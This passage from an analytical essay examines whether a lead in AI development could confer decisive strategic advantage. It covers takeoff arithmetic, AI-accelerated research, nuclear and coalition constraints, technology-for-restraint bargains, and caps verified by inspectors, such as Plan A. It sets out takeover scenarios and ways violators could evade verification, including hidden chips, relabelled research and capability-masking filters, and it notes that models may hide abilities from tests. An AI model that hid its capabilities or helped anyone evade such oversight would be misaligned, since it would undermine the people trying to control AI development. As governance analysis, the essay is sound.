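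Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might pull far enough ahead to dominate even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes everything move 10 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is three years. If it makes everything move 100 times faster, the equivalent is about four months.

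In his boldest comparison, Kokotajlo gives the Germany of 1939 a 90 percent chance of winning a war against the entire world of 1910. This estimate ignores supply. A modern army needs fuel, spare parts and trading partners, and the world of 1910 could not have provided many of the things Germany's army used.

A project could get years ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use every public discovery while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more easily from an entire economy than from one laboratory.

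In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the top company has a one-year lead that later narrows to six months. Kokotajlo equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range reaches the 30-year mark.

#### The mistake in the argument

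Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose rivals find 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If everyone starts finding 300 ideas a year, rivals can match those 90 in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's rule, the lead required for dominance also falls, from 30 years to three. Both of those leads equal 900 ideas, so the faster pace has not brought the leader any closer to dominance.

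Whether a lead confers dominance depends on how much of the leader's progress is private. If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's stock of secrets would grow as its research sped up. It would stay three years ahead, which would now be enough for dominance. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public discoveries, its lead in time would shrink sharply. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing two cars equally.

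A public baseline made of published methods could make dominance less likely even while speeding up everyone's progress, because it would help rivals as well as the leader. A hosted advisor could have the same effect to the extent that it helped rivals with research.

Kokotajlo still thinks a gradual takeoff could end in dominance if one company were doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose description of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo had adopted, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could take control of it through lobbying and activism. In that case, the company would need a lead large enough to overcome one country's laws and institutions before it faced any foreign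 army.

### Turning months into a ratio

If capability doubles every *d* months, a competitor that is *L* months behind is behind by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

In 2026, public models trailed their developers' internal models by about two months on average, and open-weight models trailed the best public models by about four months. The table shows how much of a capability advantage such lags give the leader at different rates of progress, and how long a lag would make the leader ten times as capable as the follower.

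| Capability doubles every | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 12-month lag | Lag needed for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 months** | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| **3.5 months** | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 11 times | 12 months |
| **2 months** | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times | 6.6 months |
| **1 month** | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times | 3.3 months |

The top two rows come from measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In *METR Time Horizons*, the more recent models imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The last two rows are hypothetical.

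The tenfold threshold is an assumption, because nobody knows what ratio would confer dominance. The answer also depends on how capability is measured. A model that can do ten-hour tasks has ten times the time horizon of one that can do one-hour tasks, but an army that uses it is not necessarily ten times as strong. On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and Kokotajlo used that gap for a country able to conquer the world as it was 30 years earlier. No one has shown how many doublings of time horizon would change the odds of winning a war by that much.

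One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested basing the estimate on economic power. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by brute force, so the necessary advantage should be no larger than that. It could be much smaller if the AI were good at persuasion or found a specific weakness to exploit. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that could lead to a takeover and find a measure for each.

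### When internal models build their successors

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but a lab can use each model to help build the next, which could shorten the doubling time. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. A rival follows the same path four months later. After eight months the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival, and after 15 months it is 4.8 times as capable, although the lag is still four months.

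There is now some evidence that this feedback has begun. In an 11-week assessment with access to internal data, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

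Different ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

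The acceleration is much harder for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but including the internal models rules that out.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also thought Anthropic might have been slow to recognize this.

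How much a faster leader pulls ahead depends on when its rivals speed up too. Take a rival four months behind, with capability doubling every seven months at the old pace. The leader then works at twice that pace for a year:

| What the rival does | Leader's capability relative to the rival's after a year |
|---|---|
| **Keeps the old pace** | 4.9 times |
| **Doubles its pace four months later, when its own models are good enough** | 2.2 times |
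| **Doubles its pace at the same time, using a public model** | 1.5 times |

In the last row, the ratio is the same as at the start, and the lag has fallen to two months. Prompt public access could therefore stop the feedback from widening the gap, but only if the public model were good enough at AI research to have the same effect as the internal one and the host let rivals use it for that purpose.

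*Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which AI speeds up software research 84-fold for insiders in February 2029 and 9-fold for outsiders with a three-month-old model. In one month, insiders would do seven years of ordinary research and outsiders would do nine months. These figures measure the speed of research rather than capability, so the ninefold ratio between the two speedups means that the capability gap would be growing very quickly, not that insiders would be nine times as powerful.

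### What could slow the compounding

A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that even researchers who work much faster may speed up a lab only modestly. AI capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

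Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work four times as fast to double it and nine times as fast to triple it. Good ideas also become harder to find as labs use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the 12 times that staff informally report.

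Cotra concludes that AI is already helping a great deal and that its help could compound extremely rapidly. But in the same calculation, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the lab's pace. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether research speeds up faster than the work needed for each doubling of capability grows. Suppose each doubling doubles researchers' speed, but the next one takes 1.5 times as much research. If only researchers' speed matters, each doubling takes 25 percent less time than the last. If experiments matter as much as researchers' speed and the computing power for them stays fixed, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling takes 6 percent longer. If a doubling takes four months at first, then after ten more doublings it would take about a week in the first case and seven months in the second.

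If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the limit would be tighter still, because faster researchers would have to wait for results. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Revenue is another source of feedback because labs can spend it on more computing power, but this feedback rewards companies that sell their models. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

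### What a lead would have to overcome

#### Nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. Military capability must jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise by developing their own systems. The new capability must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

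The second condition is very hard to meet. A state that expects to win an all-out war might still avoid one because it would lose a major city. If a rival launches 300 warheads and the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is only 5 percent. If the leader has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, that figure rises to 74 percent.

These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently. An attack on the rival's command system might disable all 300 warheads at once, or none of them. AI could be especially useful for finding such a shared weakness, but the attacker could not test the whole attack beforehand and would risk losing its own cities if it failed.

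#### Factories

A state also has to build whatever its AI designs. Suppose the leader gets the design for a new weapon 12 months before its rival, both need the same time to start production, and the leader can then make 100 a month. When the rival finishes its first weapon, the leader has 1,200. But if the rival has larger factories and makes 300 a month, it catches up six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within about a year and a half of starting production, or stop the rival from building its own weapons.

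AI could also shorten production times, for instance by running robotic factories. But someone would first have to build enough robots, and rivals with satellites would probably see the construction.

#### Coalitions

A leader needs a longer lead to be ten times as strong as all its rivals together than to be ten times as strong as the runner-up. If nine rivals each have a tenth of the leader's capability and can combine it additively, the leader is only about 1.1 times as strong as the coalition. To be ten times as strong as all nine combined, it would need to be 90 times as capable as each of them. If capability doubles every two months, that would take a lead of 13 months, compared with 6.6 months to be ten times as capable as each.

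Some capabilities combine across countries much better than others. Nine countries can pool their factories and run nine times as many copies of a model. But if none of their models can find a certain flaw, running more copies may not help them find it.

Kokotajlo expected coalitions to have trouble sharing AI research, because it depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A public advisor could partly solve this by bringing every member up to the same level without any agreement among them. But in a conflict with the leader, the coalition could count only on an advisor with open weights.

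The proposal to give everyone each new model before building the next relies on coalitions being strong enough to beat any defector. The table of lags shows when that could fail. If public models trail internal ones by two months, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as anyone with the public advisor when capability doubles every seven months, and 16 times as capable when capability doubles every two weeks.

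### One secret instead of a general lead

Averages can hide a large advantage in a single field. Another reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a broad strategic advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a tall one, which is overwhelming superiority in one important capability.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 suggest what a tall advantage might look like. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

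The two companies did not name the affected systems or say how serious the weaknesses are. An earlier published finding shows how much one mathematical result can weaken a cryptographic scheme. CyberScoop reported that an AI system and a human researcher had found a shortcut that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme for protecting messages against quantum computers. If strength falls from 128 bits to 64, a machine that tries a trillion keys a second needs seven months to try them all instead of about ten billion billion years. Anthropic has said the new weaknesses are unrelated to its published work of this kind.

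If a state had found the weaknesses first, kept them secret and been able to exploit them, it might have read its rivals' messages or forged their software updates while everyone else went on trusting the affected systems. This could have happened even if its models had only matched everyone else's in every other field. A public advisor that was just as good on average would not have protected people who did not know to ask about the weaknesses.

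However, two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so this kind of secret may not stay exclusive for long. The advantage also disappears once the targets change their systems. Both companies had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch.

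A discovery that let an attacker read a rival's messages would not by itself stop the rival's missiles. It would be decisive only if it gave access to something the rival could not do without, such as its nuclear command system, and if the attacker could act before the rival noticed.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures make misuse harder, but they also weaken the public advisor in a field where a private discovery could matter most.

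### The danger of expecting a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-undermining. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their survival. But a rival that believes the same things will see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and may attack data centers and chip factories before the project is finished. States could therefore start a war over a decisive lead even if no state would ever have achieved one.

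The rival might limit itself to a cyberattack or a conventional strike and hope that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival thinks the leader's project has an 80 percent chance of leading to the rival's subjugation, and that an attack would have a 50 percent chance of preventing this. If the rival considers nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation, the attack looks worthwhile as long as its risk of causing nuclear war is below 20 percent. If the rival puts the chance of subjugation at only 10 percent, that threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

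A public advisor could make an attack less likely by lowering the rival's estimate of the lead, but only if the rival believes that the advisor is close to the leader's best system. Secret internal models make that hard to believe. A rival that knows progress has accelerated, but not by how much, might assume that the leader is far ahead.

Katzke and Futerman identify two more dangers that remain even if nobody attacks. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capability rose extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. A system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the people who control it enormous power at home, probably more than a democracy could keep in check.

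If these dangers are as serious as the argument assumes, each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only because it expects others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as the first example of two firms.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is conditional, and they do not try to show that its assumptions are true. A government that expects only a moderate military or economic advantage has less reason to fear its rival's project, but it may also see less danger in racing. The conclusion that states could verify restraint also depends on a superintelligence project being easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies that use internal models to speed up AI research also sell models to the public.

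Katzke and Futerman give three cases in which racing might not provoke an attack: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. A public baseline that kept rivals close to the frontier would make them more likely to think they could still win. They would then have less reason to bomb the leader's data centers, but more reason to build their own.

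## Combining a public advisor with limits on private development

Keeping rivals near the frontier may make them less afraid of the leader, but it also encourages them to build their own systems. An enforced cap on private capability could reduce that incentive. Proposals that combine a public advisor with a cap would offer laggards capability they would otherwise have had to develop, and would limit everyone's private capability to somewhat above that level.

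### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model a bargain of this kind. Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate units of AI knowledge, and the leader starts *G* units ahead. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. Every accident costs both states λ.
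3. Each advance of the frontier has a probability θ of producing *transformative AI*, which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser pays κ.
4. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

States also benefit from their knowledge along the way. Each period, a unit that only one state has is worth α to it, and a unit that both have is worth α/2 to each. If α is 0.9 and the leader has five units, three of which the laggard also has, the leader gets 3.15 per period and the laggard gets 1.35. Sharing one more unit would shift 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard.

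Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit, so the gap stays at *G*. If either state breaks the agreement, sharing ends for good and the states compete again. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

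The laggard keeps its word if it is far enough behind, because it would probably lose a race anyway. The leader shares if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. A leader will also share with a distant laggard if the laggard's accidents would be costly enough. In one of the paper's examples, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per period, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative, and losing costs four times as much as winning gains:

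| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 unit** | Would share | Would break its word | Race |
| **2 units** | Shares | Keeps its word | Bargain holds |
| **3 or more units** | Would stop sharing | Would keep its word | Race |

If the harm from losing falls to a quarter of its original value, the leader stops sharing at every gap because it no longer fears a race enough. A public advisor that makes defeat less harmful could therefore weaken the leader's reason to keep supplying it.

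The bargain can survive some cheating. A laggard that does research in secret still has to spend resources on it, and an accident would reveal it. Secret research isn't worth it if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful. A leader might also hide its discoveries, so Stafford and Trager consider a fixed schedule on which the leader hands over one unit every few periods. This can also work, but bad luck may end it, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has found nothing or is withholding discoveries.

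#### Why cash may not work

If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race but shares no technology, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it always keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

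Giving the laggard access to a hosted advisor falls somewhere between giving it technology and giving it cash. The laggard benefits while it has access, but if the leader cuts it off, the laggard keeps only what it learned from the advisor's answers. Published methods or open weights would better preserve the laggard's threat, making the leader's promise more believable, but they would also be more useful to a laggard that meant to cheat.

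### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main precedent for this bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division between countries that had them and countries that did not. The superpowers then added a guarantee of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In return, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

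About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager partly credit civilian assistance and the protection that nuclear powers offer their allies. They also discuss a dissenting historian, Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up weapons, and that it was willing to help some states outside the treaty. They reply that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of help was essential to persuading the countries that had to give something up.

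Assistance has also helped countries build bombs. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. North Korea, which had received a Soviet research reactor, joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

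According to studies that Stafford and Trager cite, states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. One of these studies also finds that states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are less likely to start a weapons program. Some of the link between help and weapons may come from states that already wanted weapons and asked for help for that reason. Even so, the findings suggest that sharing nuclear technology without a binding promise not to build weapons is dangerous, and that such a promise helps but isn't always kept.

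An AI bargain would be harder than the nuclear one in two ways. Inspectors can tell a power reactor from a bomb factory, mostly by following the nuclear material, but the same AI model may be able to both advise a doctor and write training code for its successor. A cap on private AI would also require the leader to hold back, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading states keep the weapons they already had.

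### What a cap could limit

A cap needs something that an inspector can measure. There are four main candidates:

| Limit on | What is measured | Who could check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Calculations used to train a model | Governments that track chips and inspect data centers | Better methods get more capability from the same compute |
| **Tested capability** | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Tests miss an ability, or the model hides it |
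| **Speed of development** | Computing spent on capability research, or capability gained per month | Auditors inside the labs | Labs relabel research as something else |
| **Gap between internal and public models** | Difference in scores, or time between internal use and release | Testers with access to both models | Capability can still rise quickly for everyone |

#### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to count. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and run at 40 percent of that capacity, they do about 10²⁶ calculations in 30 days. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ as its threshold for a frontier model. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the same chips would reach that number in three days. Both laws impose duties above their thresholds without forbidding anything, but a treaty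 could use similar numbers as limits.

Tracking advanced AI chips is feasible because their supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favor of limits, describes chip hardware that could also help: it reports its location, connects only to approved chips and stops working when a license runs out. Such features need protection from tampering, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

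A limit on training compute only loosely constrains what a finished model can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a lab could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that once would have needed nine times as much compute. A lab can also get more ability from the same training compute by distilling a stronger model or letting a finished model work longer on each problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that inspectors will need to check more than a model's total training compute or the split between training and use.

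#### Tested capability

Tests measure the danger more directly. In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with required technical testing. A rule based on such tests could cap a model's score on automating AI research, for example, without restricting its medical knowledge.

But a test usually comes after training, when the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model keeps learning afterward. The AI Futures Project imagines a Chinese company discovering in 2031 how to make models learn on the job, which would undermine every approval based on testing before deployment.

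#### Speed

Limiting speed addresses the race most directly. One example is Gan's common rule, which sets the same research share for all labs. Another is a ceiling that rises on announced dates, so that nobody gains by being ready a week early. Batch auctions similarly remove the value of a tiny lead in trading.

Limits on private development would be hard to enforce. A lab could describe an experiment as safety research or customer service when its main result was a stronger model. A better algorithm could also double the progress from the same research budget, and auditors who watched only the budget would not notice the faster progress.

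#### The gap between internal and public models

A limit on how far private models can exceed the public one fits most naturally with a public advisor. *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes one version, in which companies release a model publicly before using it internally for AI research. An insider could then gain little from a better internal model, because the public would already have it. The essay acknowledges that internal use helps a company judge whether a model is safe, but favors learning this in lower-stakes settings.

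Keeping the gap between private and public models small does not slow the frontier. A lab that gains 4 points of capability a month and releases a new model every month never has a gap above about 4 points, yet its public model improves by 48 points a year. Companies could also appear to comply with a limit on this gap by releasing a model with filters that block its most valuable uses. To prevent this, testers would have to compare the public version, filters included, with what the company's employees use.

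#### Combining them

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests requiring permission only for training that exceeds a compute threshold and aims at certain abilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Companies could keep improving an advisor for medicine, law or education without permission. The weakness of this proposal is that it judges training by its aim, when general skill at coding and mathematics helps AI research whatever the developer intended. A compute limit backed by tests would still be more practical than any single cap, because regulators could use chip counts to choose which projects to test, and the tests could catch gains that chip counts miss.

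### Proposals and commitments so far

#### Calls for a halt or a slower pace

In October 2025 an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Its signers included AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders, according to Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what such a ban might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training, restricted dangerous research and tracked AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current, safe AI, which would preserve the public baseline while frontier development stopped.

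On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that these tools are for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers acknowledge that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a competitive disadvantage.

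In September Amodei went further and argued for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

#### The White House Accord

The commitment that followed was much weaker. On September 29, 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for the companies to set up four layers of safety checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei signed it but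 described it as only "a start".

In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs more careful. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent. These figures depend on the scenario, but they suggest that most of the risk would remain with audits alone. The accord's outside evaluators could be more useful if they also measured the gap between internal and public models. None of the companies has promised to limit that gap.

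#### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine broad access with a cap. It recommends a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan's text, explains how it would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate existing ones, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent. The chips would go to data centers that each side could audit.

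Existing companies would keep training and selling models under a limit on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. The resulting models would be available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years using those systems to work on safety.

Companies would also have to publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the rule as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. The group behind the plan argues, in a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, that a company's main protection from competitors is its better algorithms, so sharing them removes the incentive to race for more. This is close to the ideal open source that slows labs in Gan's model. A commenter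 on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement, objects that being first would still have value. The moving ceiling partly answers this objection, because a company that found a better method early could not use it to go above the ceiling.

Plan A depends on an agreement that does not exist. Its authors recognize that a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China are obstacles, Axios reported.

### How quickly inspectors must find a violation

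Suppose the rules allow private capability to exceed the public baseline by *m*, and a margin of *D* would let its holder dominate everyone else. A violator that gains *v* a month over a baseline that stands still becomes dangerous after

(*D* − *m*)/*v* months.

Inspectors have to detect the violation before then. If stopping the violator takes another *r* months, they have only (*D* − *m*)/*v* − *r*.

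For example, if the baseline is 90 points and the private cap is 100, the permitted margin is 10 points. If a margin of 40 points is dangerous, a violator that starts at the cap and gains 5 points a month needs six months to reach it. Inspectors with a 30 percent chance of noticing in any month have an 88 percent chance of catching the violator in time, assuming that they can stop it at once.

Raising the baseline to 98 narrows the permitted margin to 2. But a violator may also learn from the better public system and gain 10 points a month instead of 5. A higher baseline also matters to outsiders who have no private model and start from whatever the public has. Suppose that any system above 130 is dangerous, even if others are close behind:

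| | Baseline of 90 | Baseline of 98, same pace | Baseline of 98, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensed lab reaches a 40-point margin** | 6 months | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| **Outsider starting at the baseline reaches 130** | 8 months | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |

A higher baseline therefore gives inspectors more time to detect a lab seeking dominance only if it does little to speed up that lab's research, and it always gives them less time to detect an outsider who wants a system of a given strength. This is a good reason to limit the public advisor's help with AI research specifically. According to the critical essay *AI 2040*, Plan A would do this through a rule that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research".

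#### Hidden chips and stored-up progress

A violator could also use chips that inspectors fail to find. If it had 1.5 percent of the chips in the example, and progress were proportional to compute, work that takes six months with all the chips would take 33 years. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability, so the same work would take about four years. The AI Futures Project itself estimates somewhat more than a decade for a project with hidden chips. Published algorithms would help such a project, because it could use every new idea without risking exposure by stealing it.

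Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies a larger danger. The plan would hold back software while the world's stock of computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. Together, the two increases would make it about 600 times as fast. If the six months in the example shrank in proportion, inspectors would have about a week in 2033 and about seven hours in 2040.

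A violator could also start with a jump, because under Plan A everyone can read about algorithms that the rules forbid. If adopting them immediately added 20 points in the example, the time would fall from six months to two, even without extra compute.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, replies that speed may not be the main source of risk, because people would also know more about making AI safe by the time the deal broke down. This is a fair response to the concern about accidents, but less so to the one about dominance, since a violator that moved quickly could take control before anyone else could respond.

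#### Stopping a violator

Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's computing power. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada, and each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could withhold permission and bomb the data centers.

Forethought doubts that either side would go through with it. China would expect the United States to destroy Chinese data centers in return, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere. The evidence might also be ambiguous. As *AI 2040* points out, radar can show that missiles are coming, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The essay also criticizes the plan for giving the two governments no procedure for settling ordinary disputes. One of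 the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited improvements.

Forethought tentatively prefers to start by limiting chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too restrictive, governments could add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying chips they already had. However, software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does.

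### Objections and replies

The leading country has a reason to refuse Plan A, which would narrow the gap, whereas Stafford and Trager's bargain keeps it constant. By Forethought's figures, the American share of world computing power would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. China would also gain access to all the algorithms, so if the deal then collapsed, it would be in a much better position to win. China may also be less interested in the deal than the plan assumes. *AI 2040* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders would see it as a threat serious enough to justify such an intrusive agreement. Both objections fit the model, in which a bargain fails if the laggard is too close or too far behind. If a public advisor brought the laggard almost level, the bargain would need much stronger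 enforcement, because the laggard would have too little to lose by racing.

Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. A costly license could keep newcomers out, and a cap could preserve the companies' current ranking. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that publishing research would make it easier to enter the market, because a newcomer could buy computing power and go straight to training a frontier model. This argument applies to Plan A but not to a compute limit or a testing rule alone. More entrants would also give inspectors more projects to watch.

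Armed forces would probably ask for exemptions because they would not want foreign inspectors looking at their systems. But an exemption would leave out the private capability that rivals fear most, and competition would move there. Without an exemption, verification would have to work even against governments determined to cheat. A possible compromise would let armed forces run models that inspectors had already approved, on chips that inspectors had counted, but not train stronger ones. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm this without seeing military plans. The US military gave up its more accurate GPS signal only when it had another advantage to replace it, and generals may want something similar before they accept a limit on AI.

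The most common economic objection is that a cap would delay cures and growth. *Keep the Future Human* argues that specialized AI tools would remain an enormous industry under a compute limit, because companies would work on improving smaller systems. *Plan A* forecasts that American output will grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2033 even with its restrictions. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects 30 to 60 percent, still far faster than any growth in history. These forecasts are very uncertain, and they assume that AI below the cap is already extremely capable. If a government set the cap near today's models instead, the lost benefits could be much larger.

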